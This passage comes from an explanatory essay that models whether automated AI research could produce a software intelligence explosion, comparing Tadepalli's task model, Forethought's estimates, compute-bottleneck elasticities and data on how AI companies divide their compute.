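| η | μ | r_E | r_C | Change in growth rate per doubling of A, in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Halves |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | Falls 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No change |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Rises 15% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 | Rises 15% |

In the last row, efficiency responds to technology twice as strongly as in the row above, but the growth rate speeds up by the same amount because people are the tighter constraint. Tadepalli's central estimates point to the opposite, with r_E barely above 1 and r_C well above 1.

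Whether the capability condition holds can depend on the value chosen for σ. If λμ/β is 0.6, Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 gives an r_C of about 1.5, which would allow an explosion. The σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the US economy gives an r_C of about 0.86, which would rule one out.

In this model, any path that satisfies both conditions also sends A to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this second result depends on power laws. If dA/dt were proportional to A × log(A), growth would eventually overtake every exponential, but A would still be finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and treats the vertical line as a sign that something outside the model must limit growth before then. One such limit could be the time each trip around the loop takes. Growth can become vertical only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, but building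 and testing a new AI system may always take some minimum time.

### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli measures capability by the share of human tasks that AI can do, so the model does not separately represent an AI that is better than any human at a task. If a system became better than the best scientists at choosing research directions, the model would count its skill as an efficiency gain, equivalent to more compute on that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is prominent in some other forecasts.

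The treatment also lets a large quantity of adequate work replace outstanding work within a single task, which is a smaller version of the problem that motivated the model. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. It is least convincing for tasks such as choosing what to study, where a thousand mediocre proposals may contain nothing as useful as a single very good proposal.

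The model also never reaches full automation, and Tadepalli says that studying a fully automated laboratory would require a different model. If AI automated the last task, no task would need people, so the human-bottleneck bound would disappear and r_C would no longer matter. The ceiling of L + X would remain, because Tadepalli's proof of it holds for any path of automation. A laboratory that automated everything but never improved its efficiency would still have a fixed amount of research labour, and its growth would still fade.

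### Starting from full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson begin with a laboratory that has already automated all its work. They then hold hardware constant and ask whether software progress speeds up or slows down. AI has no tasks left to learn, so their argument doesn't involve spreading chips over new tasks, and it doesn't involve human labour either.

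In a toy model of these dynamics, chips run identical AI researchers, each writing one paper a month. The laboratory starts with one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. In one scenario, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In the other scenario, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after 8 months.

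Research gets harder in both scenarios, but each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. Progress therefore accelerates if the papers needed for each doubling increase by less than a factor of two. Forethought expresses this with r, the number of software doublings for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and in the long run r is about 0.63 in the first scenario and 1.7 in the second.

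Ord makes the same argument in one step. If AI does all of the research, research labour is compute times efficiency. Substituting this into Jones's equation, where A is efficiency, makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. This is Tadepalli's efficiency condition with η equal to 1. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because it increases the number of AI workers without making them more intelligent. Ord considers it a rough lower bound on what AI could do if it also worked on its own intelligence.

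On this account, a fixed stock of chips does not prevent an explosion, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought considers such an explosion at least decently likely. Even if progress later fizzled, it could be fast at first. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 32-fold in 300 days.

The size of the initial workforce is less certain, because the first systems able to do all of the research may need a lot of compute for each task. Forethought gives the example of AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

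Forethought's r covers capability as well as efficiency. A capability improvement counts as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. Combining the two is harmless once AI can do every task, because any later improvement makes AI better at tasks it can already do, which Tadepalli would also call efficiency. Before then, a laboratory whose AI was learning new tasks quickly might misleadingly appear to have a high r, although those gains would add no labour and would stop when there were no more tasks to learn. Tadepalli's two numbers could be used to tell such a laboratory from one whose automated workforce was growing.

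Holding hardware constant may also lower r itself. All the historical evidence comes from years when compute was growing. Researchers had more chips for experiments each year, and each new scale of hardware let them find easy improvements that nobody could look for before. Forethought therefore halves its rough guess for r, from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2.

A later and more formal version, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), adds a ceiling on how good software can become. The paper places this ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated systems. The returns fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of software and reach zero at the ceiling, so an explosion on fixed compute eventually ends. The paper gives about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year,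 and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. These figures depend heavily on guesses, especially about where the ceiling lies.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the concern about hardware scale, in which better algorithms improve AI's capabilities only as long as there is enough training compute to make use of them. If training compute then stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving, even if automated researchers kept discovering better algorithms. But researchers may have favoured algorithms that work at large scale because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that do more with small training runs, so past experience might understate what is possible with fixed compute.

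### Inference efficiency as a second loop

Tadepalli and Forethought both use a single level of technology throughout their models. Cunningham and colleagues' main measure of technology covers only the compute needed for training. The compute a trained system needs to run, called inference compute, is separate and directly determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat inference efficiency as its own field of research, with its own stock of ideas.

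Their effective inference compute is inference efficiency times the chips available for inference, which corresponds to X = νZ. The model then contains two loops. In the core loop, better training algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better training algorithms. In the inference loop, more capable AI finds better inference algorithms, which let the same chips do more research, including research on training. Acceleration requires

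core loop + (a × b)/(d_T × d_I) > 1

Here a is the percentage by which training research speeds up when effective inference compute rises by 1 percent, and b is the percentage by which inference research speeds up when training algorithms improve by 1 percent and so make AI more capable. The two numbers in the denominator measure how far each field is from sustaining its own growth, so the faster ideas get harder to find, the larger these numbers are.

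Suppose the core loop has a strength of 0.8. If a = 0.2, b = 0.3, d_T = 0.5 and d_I = 0.4, the inference loop has a strength of 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, and the total is 1.1. Progress then accelerates even with chips, training compute and human researchers all fixed, although neither loop is strong enough to cause this alone.

Adding the loops suggests a different conclusion from Tadepalli's. If the core loop exceeded 1, progress would accelerate with no improvement in inference efficiency, whereas for Tadepalli both efficiency and capability must improve fast enough. The conclusions differ partly because the definitions do. Cunningham and colleagues treat a system that does better work for the same running cost as strengthening the core loop, but Tadepalli counts better work on an already automated task as an efficiency gain.

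The rest of the difference comes from the period each condition covers. Cunningham and colleagues use the strength of each link at one moment, and note that acceleration now does not guarantee acceleration later. Tadepalli's condition describes the strength the links eventually reach. At any one moment, efficiency and automation both contribute to research in Tadepalli's model too. In the laboratory with ten units of compute, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research capacity by about 0.09 percent when half of tasks are automated and by 0.62 percent when four fifths are. Automation contributes less and less over the same range, and nothing beyond the threshold. In the first table, growth without any efficiency gains therefore rises in the early rows and fades in the later ones.

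Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak. They cite an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns diminish much more slowly.

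If the same happens elsewhere in AI research, a would fall towards zero as effective inference compute grew, and the inference loop would disappear. Inference efficiency could then keep accelerating while training research did not. In that case, the laboratory would have ever more copies of systems whose capabilities were improving slowly. The evidence is thin, since the agents' results come from a single run on one optimisation problem. The spending covered both experiments and inference, so we cannot tell which of the two stopped producing gains.

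## Experiments, training and customers compete for the same chips

A laboratory has to divide compute among research tasks and also decide how much to use for running AI researchers. While a chip is running an AI researcher, it cannot be used for experiments, training the next model or serving customers.

Experiments compete most closely with AI researchers for chips, because research needs both. Experiment compute is what a laboratory uses to test research ideas, for instance by training one small model with a new method and another with the old one. An AI researcher that proposes ten new methods an hour is of little use if no chips are free to try them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further, arguing that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, the laboratory should run no copies of it,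 because each copy takes chips away from experiments.

That follows only if the AI contributes only ideas and the laboratory already has more good ideas than it can test. If an AI researcher notices on the first day that a month-long experiment is failing, it can save far more compute than it uses.

### How AI companies divide their compute

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, and the best figures measure spending, not chip-hours.

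| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users |

Epoch AI estimated the 2024 figures from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. The even split in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used a reported $4.1 billion in training costs and calculated the cost of serving customers from the company's reported revenue and profit margin.

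The figures for 2026 are firmer because they are based on the prospectus Anthropic filed that October, before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of that, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. The amounts for free users and for research are the outlet's estimates. Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool and reports that customers want more compute than it has, so using a chip-hour for research probably means forgoing a sale.

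None of these figures isolates Z, the compute that runs AI researchers. Anthropic's $5.9 billion includes the cost of experiments and training as well as of running Claude for its own staff.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs that produce released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They find 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

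A laboratory could run more AI researchers by taking chips from other uses, but only once. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers in the first half of 2026, its compute for everything else would have risen by about half at most, and it would have lost the revenue that pays for chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also sell access to the models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

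These divisions considerably reduce the number of virtual researchers. Trammell and Korinek reach their figure of about 10 million by assuming that all of the world's Nvidia processors run virtual researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By the same calculation, a laboratory that had a tenth of those processors and used a tenth of its share to run virtual researchers would have about 100,000 of them.

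### A third limit on research

If a laboratory always gives AI researchers the same share of its chips, leaving the other uses out of the model makes little difference to Tadepalli's condition for an explosion. A smaller share lowers effective compute, research capacity and the threshold α*, but it doesn't change the efficiency and capability returns, r_E and r_C, because these depend on rates of improvement.

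The omission matters much more if research capacity, R, and experiments are complements. Suppose that progress depends on an average of R and the number of experiments, E, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. If E is fixed, then even unlimited research capacity can raise that average only to some multiple of E, written here as kE. The growth rate of technology then has a third limit:

growth rate of A ≤ δ (kE)^λ A^(−β)

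The right-hand side falls towards zero as A rises, just as it does when AI keeps learning new tasks but never becomes more efficient. Tadepalli's two conditions would still be necessary for a software intelligence explosion but no longer sufficient, so any probability calculated from them alone would be too high.

Leaving out the chips used for experiments may also make the estimated returns to research too high. Tadepalli divides past gains in efficiency by the growth in research staff, but researchers also had more chips for experiments each year, as Forethought notes about its own estimate of r.

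### The ceiling from experiments

How low this third limit is depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, Tom Davidson works out the answer with the same kind of average that the task model uses. Y is the speed of software progress, K the compute for experiments and L all research labour, human and automated:

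Y = [ ½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

As before, ρ is (σ−1)/σ, but σ now measures how well labour substitutes for experiment compute, not how well one research task substitutes for another. Today's values of K, L and Y all count as 1. If ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / ( ½ K^(−0.2) + ½ L^(−0.2) )^5

With K held at 1, ten times as much labour raises the speed of progress to about 2.8 times its current level, a thousand times as much raises it to 10.4 times, and a million times as much to 23.6 times. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the speed approaches 1/(½)^5 = 2^5 = 32, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers, however clever, could not make software improve more than 32 times as fast as it does now.

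In general the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), and it changes quickly with ρ.

| ρ | σ | Highest possible speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI had used a ρ of −0.4, based on an estimate of how easily US manufacturers substitute between labour and capital. They argued that a software explosion would end early at that value. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

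The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. Each weight is the percentage by which progress would speed up today if its input rose by 1 percent. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling would be about 410 if the weight on compute were 0.3 instead of 0.5, and about 6 if it were 0.7. Forethought offers no measurement of the weights.

AI researchers and experiments use the same chips, so when AI researchers need less compute to run, a laboratory can run as many as before and move the freed chips to experiments. This can raise the ceiling a little. If half of the laboratory's research chips ran AI researchers at the start, experiment compute, K, could at most double, and the ceiling would rise from 32 to 64.

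### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Forethought doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. The manufacturing studies typically observe factories in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Most of the studies also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find production methods that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory's work in days, so the long-run estimates could apply almost immediately.

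The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That speedup alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 that the manufacturing figure implies, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

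Forethought also thinks the ceiling is too low. Researchers with unlimited time could design experiments better, run them on smaller models, stop the hopeless ones early and make every piece of software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such improvements to make. Some routes to better AI, such as writing better software around an existing model, need few large experiments, and a laboratory could switch to whichever route needed the least compute. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

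This part of the argument infers ρ from a judgement, based on conversations with AI researchers, about how fast research could go. Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on that speed. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on unchanged hardware.

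Forethought adds that the value of ρ within its range makes little difference early on, while labour is at most a thousand times the human contribution. The formula only partly supports this, because with a thousand times today's labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

The history of AI research is another reason to doubt a low ceiling. Since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet started the current wave of deep learning, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so if they were strong complements, labour should have become a hard limit long ago. If the inputs were in balance in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, 1 percent more compute would now speed up progress by only about 0.015 percent, and 1 percent more labour by nearly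 1 percent. Companies would have had little reason to keep buying chips for research, yet they bought more every year. If ρ is −0.2, the gain from 1 percent more compute is about 0.11 percent, which fits their behaviour better.

The argument is weaker if research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Forethought says these runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments of that size are possible now than ten years ago. Measured this way, the compute input did not grow faster than labour.

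### Two estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ using data from AI companies instead of factories. Their data include 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. How much more depends on how well one replaces the other:

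ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

When the ratio of the average wage to the price of compute rises by 1 percent, research compute per employee rises by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu fit this relationship to the data with a separate constant for each company, so that lasting differences between companies do not affect the result. They find a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

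They then replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute (times a constant, because researchers can learn from runs smaller than the largest). The estimate of σ becomes −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs cannot replace each other at all.

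An invented example shows why the definition reverses the answer. Suppose a company's wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and both compute per researcher and the size of the largest training run grow a hundredfold. If the input is raw compute, σ is 2, so compute and labour look like substitutes. But a frontier-sized experiment now needs a hundred times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much as before, and the company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher. If the input is frontier-sized experiments, σ is 0, because the higher price did not lead the company to replace experiments with people.

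Whitfill and Wu's model holds research compute fixed, and its outcome depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, algorithms improve explosively when λ is greater than β, the same condition that Ord derives in a model without experiments. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

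We cannot tell from the data which definition is right. Adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate of σ a great deal, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct measure. But the data for the frontier version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

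The reported ratio may also measure something other than what they needed. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on final training runs, so much of what the company called training was probably experimentation. An error of constant size would not bias the estimate of σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant. The method also assumes that companies can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. If other companies were as short of chips as Anthropic reports it was, compute per employee partly reflects how much suppliers could deliver.

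Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think the available data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they find it unclear whether experiments do.

### Better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The ceiling of 32 depends on the assumption that a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed amount of experimentation. Forethought objects that the relevant input to research is experiments, and that the same chips can run more of them as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a laboratory can train twice as many such models. Both inputs to research then grow while the number of chips stays the same.

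The ceiling also describes a single moment. It gives the speed of research if labour rises while the rest of technology stays as it is. In an intelligence explosion, ideas accumulate, and those that researchers find this month change what the same chips can do next month. A model of the whole process needs a formula like Davidson's inside the idea production function, with both inputs improving as A rises:

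dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) F(A^ε K, A^η Z)^λ

K is the stock of chips for experiments, and Z is the stock that runs AI researchers, who do all of the research here. Both stocks are constant. F combines the two inputs in the same way as the formula for Y. The exponent η is the efficiency exponent from Tadepalli's model, and ε is its equivalent for experiments, so a 1 percent rise in technology lets the same chips run ε percent more useful experiments.

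If ε and η are equal, technology multiplies both inputs, and therefore F, by the same amount. Progress then accelerates if λη is greater than β, the same condition as without experiments. The elasticity σ affects the speed of research but not whether it accelerates. At ρ = −0.2, running AI researchers on a thousandth of the compute makes progress about 10 times faster. If experiments also need only a thousandth of the compute, progress is 1,000 times faster, well above the supposed ceiling.

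If experiments get cheaper more slowly than AI researchers do and σ is below 1, the number of experiments limits the pace of research in the long run. Growth then accelerates only if λε is greater than β. Suppose that λ and β are 1, η is 1.5 and ε is 0.8. Each doubling of technology gives the laboratory 2.8 times as many AI researchers but only 1.7 times as many experiments, and growth eventually slows by about 13 percent per doubling.

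Acceleration requires weaker conditions when σ equals 1, because gains in one input can make up for a lack of gains in the other. If F is the product of the two inputs, each raised to the power one half, the growth rate rises when λ(ε + η)/2 is greater than β. With λ and β at 1, growth would accelerate with η above 2 even if experiments never became more efficient (ε = 0). It is hard to judge from history whether η could be that large, because in other sciences a discovery does not directly make researchers more productive.

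There are reasons to expect ε to be smaller than η. The cost of experiments that use an existing model, for instance to test a new way of prompting it or to train it a little further, falls about as fast as the cost of running AI researchers. Experiments that train a new model from scratch probably do not get cheaper as quickly.

If only frontier-scale experiments are informative, ε could be zero. A better algorithm makes experiments and the largest training run more productive in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. Forethought responds that researchers may be able to predict full-scale results from ever smaller experiments. It also argues that if a shortage of near-frontier experiments held back progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly over the past decade, as such experiments became rarer. A laboratory could also fix its target level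 of capability and use each gain in efficiency to run more experiments at that level, giving up some performance in its largest model for faster research.

### Advances that need large tests

Small experiments help only if they can identify the methods that work in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that a University of Chicago team tried to find out how often they can. The team divided the main changes to language models since 2017 into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, a way of reducing a model's memory use, belongs to the second group. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem and the benefit was hard to see. It became important once models were much larger.

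The team then tested several of these changes on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, roughly a ninth of the full model's size. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text as accurately without it. Three changes that help at every scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson contrasts this with gains of 10 to 50 times from using the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, at large scale. Josephson roughly estimates that changes that need scale may account for about 99 percent of the total historical gain.

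These results show that small experiments can miss important advances, but they do not measure how often. Almost all of the gain that depends on scale comes from the transformer and its derivatives, so the evidence is close to a single example. The team trained models at only one small size, so they relied on published work for larger sizes. They judged models by how well they predicted text and left out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. The case for large experiments could be stronger for those stages, since researchers would have learned very little from a model as weak as GPT-2 about training AI systems to use tools or reason through long problems.

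Josephson also replies to Forethought's point that progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became rarer. The experiments that leading laboratories now call small use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips. They would have counted as very large a few years ago, and they may be big enough to reveal advances that truly small tests would miss.

This reply explains how past progress happened without frontier-sized tests, but it also suggests that fixed compute is less restrictive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of them were available for experiments, OpenAI could run nearly 3,000 tests of 300 chips each at the same time. Compute for experiments would then become a hard limit only if the size needed for an informative test kept growing. That size grew over the past decade, but so did the models researchers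 were trying to improve. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest training runs would eventually stop growing.

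## What a growing stock of compute changes

Buying more chips directly counteracts compute depletion. Once AI can do half of the tasks, the share it can do can at most double, so one doubling of the compute stock offsets all the remaining depletion. A laboratory whose compute doubled every year or two would soon more than offset the effect.

How much research the extra compute adds is a separate matter, because people still hold research back on the tasks that AI can't do.

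### Ten times the compute

The laboratory again has one unit of researchers, and σ is 0.5. The table gives its research capacity with 10, 100 and 1,000 units of effective compute.

| Automated share α | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | Unlimited compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.64 | 3.96 | 3.996 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9.62 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 86.8 | 294 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

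When AI can do half of the tasks, ten times the compute raises capacity by only 9 percent, because the laboratory's capacity is already close to the human-bottleneck bound of 4. When AI can do 95 percent of the tasks, the same increase raises capacity nearly eightfold. The laboratory with 10 units doesn't have enough compute for all the tasks AI can do, so researchers do some of them, and adding chips relieves that shortage immediately.

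Automation and compute raise each other's value. Going from 95 to 99 percent automation adds nothing with 10 units of compute but triples capacity with 1,000 units.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, explains the same pattern through costs. In his model, a research team divides a fixed budget between machines and people at given prices. If the machines become 1 percent more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1 percent times the machines' share of the budget. A 1 percent fall in the price of machines has the same effect, so the result applies to cheaper compute as well as better software.

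As machines improve, their share of the budget falls because the team needs to spend less on the tasks they do, so each further improvement matters less. The share rises when machines take over more tasks. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that machines do 100 times as much work per dollar as people on the tasks they can do. If they can do half of the tasks, they account for about 9 percent of the budget, and a 1 percent improvement speeds up progress by 0.09 percent. If they can do 95 percent of the tasks, they account for about 66 percent of the budget, and the same improvement speeds up progress by 0.66 percent.

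### Compute that grows at a steady rate

These comparisons hold technology fixed. Tadepalli lets technology improve but holds compute fixed, so the results below are not in that paper. They extend its equations by letting the compute stock Z grow at a constant rate g_Z while the number of researchers L stays fixed.

Suppose first that the capability returns, r_C, exceed 1 and the efficiency returns, r_E, are below 1. With fixed chips, growth in this laboratory would eventually fade because its automated workforce grows too slowly. AI learns new tasks fast enough, however, so people do not hold research back in the long run, and research capacity R becomes proportional to effective compute:

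R ≈ X = cZA^η

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so research capacity grows at

g_R = g_Z + η g_A

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. For technology to grow at a constant rate, the idea production function also requires λg_R = βg_A. Solving the two equations together gives

g_A = λg_Z / (β − λη)

g_R = g_Z / (1 − r_E)

Technology growth converges to this rate from above or below. When technology grows faster, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the supply of research labour, so growth slows. When it grows more slowly, the reverse holds and growth speeds up. The human-bottleneck bound doesn't interfere, because it grows faster than R along this path when r_C is above 1.

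If AI never became more efficient, r_E would be zero and research capacity would grow exactly as fast as compute. Jones's theory has the same result for people, with the number of researchers in place of the number of chips. Efficiency gains make research capacity grow faster than compute. For each doubling of compute, it doubles twice if r_E is 0.5 and five times if r_E is 0.8. If the compute stock doubled every two years, research capacity would double about every five months with r_E at 0.8.

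So a laboratory that doesn't meet the condition for a software intelligence explosion could still see very fast progress. That growth would be steady, though, and would depend on a continuing supply of new chips. If the supply stopped, the growth rate of technology would start falling immediately. With λ at 1 and a compute stock that had been doubling every two years, the rate would halve within about 3 years and fall to a quarter within about 9.

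The formula for g_R gives very large values when r_E is just below 1. At 0.99, research capacity would eventually double 100 times for each doubling of compute, but reaching that rate would take years. Once AI does nearly all of the tasks, the growth rate of technology can itself rise no faster than λg_Z as long as r_E is below 1. With λ at 1 and compute doubling every two years, growth would need more than 13 years to become 100 times as fast. Over the first few years, a laboratory with an r_E of 0.99 would look almost identical to one with an r_E of 1.01 if both bought chips at the same pace, even though only the first relies on new chips to speed up.

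### When new chips don't help

If r_C is below 1, growth instead falls towards zero. Buying chips faster can't prevent this, because Tadepalli's limit on growth from human labour already allows for unlimited compute. Technology would still improve without end, but by an ever smaller percentage each year. With λ and β at 1 and r_C at 0.8, it could eventually rise no faster than the fifth power of time. At that rate, each 32-fold improvement would take as long as all the progress before it.

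A growing research staff would change this result. If the staff L grew at rate n and r_C stayed below 1, the human limit would allow research capacity to grow at n/(1−r_C), by the same reasoning as for chips. When both returns are below 1 and both inputs grow, capacity grows at the slower of n/(1−r_C) and g_Z/(1−r_E). If a company doubled its compute every year but hired slowly, hiring could limit how fast its research capacity grew.

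If r_E and r_C both exceed 1, progress accelerates without any new chips. Buying them brings the acceleration forward.

| Efficiency returns r_E | Capability returns r_C | Compute fixed | Compute growing at g_Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Growth fades to zero | Steady growth at λg_Z/(β−λη) |
| Exactly 1 | Above 1 | Steady growth | Growth speeds up while compute grows |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Growth speeds up by itself | Growth speeds up by itself, sooner |
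| Any value | Below 1 | Growth fades to zero | Growth fades to zero |

The table gives the long-run outcome with a fixed number of researchers. It leaves out experiments, which limit growth if they complement AI researchers and their efficiency exponent, ε, is below η. In that case, if the laboratory expands both stocks of chips at the rate g_Z, technology's steady growth rate is λg_Z/(β−λε). With λ and β at 1, η at 0.8 and ε at 0.5, technology doubles twice for each doubling of compute, compared with five times when experiments are left out.

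New chips help more with a shortage of experiments than with a shortage of people, because chips can run experiments. This does not hold if only frontier-sized experiments are informative and the laboratory uses its new chips to make its training runs bigger.

### Better machines on a fixed set of tasks

The last row of the table shows an extreme case in which AI stops learning new tasks while chips and software keep improving. Economic history has no exact example, but Jones and Tonetti construct one by holding the set of automated tasks in US business fixed as of 1950.

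Their calculation concerns total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour don't explain. They divide its growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus general gains that affect every task. The second part is the extra gain from machines, which improve faster than people do. This gain is weighted by capital's share of income, because that measures the machines' share of the economy's costs.

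For US private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate baseline productivity growth of at most −0.1 percent a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's average share of income, 35 percent, and adding the baseline gives the measured productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, almost all of which came from machines.

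If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, machines would have improved just as much, but capital's share would have collapsed. Machine work would have become cheaper and more plentiful while the tasks left to people stayed scarce, so a growing part of all spending would have gone to people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that capital's share would have been practically zero by 2023, rather than the actual 42 percent. The 3.6-point advantage would then have added almost nothing to productivity growth, which would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

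The machines are equally good in both histories, so the loss comes entirely from the tasks they were not allowed to take over. The laboratory in the first table has the same problem when AI can do only half of its tasks. Its capacity rises from 3.64 to 3.96 whether it gets ten times as many chips or chips that do ten times as much work.

In an even more extreme calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines are infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks were all the cognitive work that people now do, which Jones and Tonetti take to account for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than 20 percent with σ at 0.3, their baseline value, and by 50 percent with σ at 0.5. This would be a one-time gain, after which the remaining tasks would determine how fast the economy grew.

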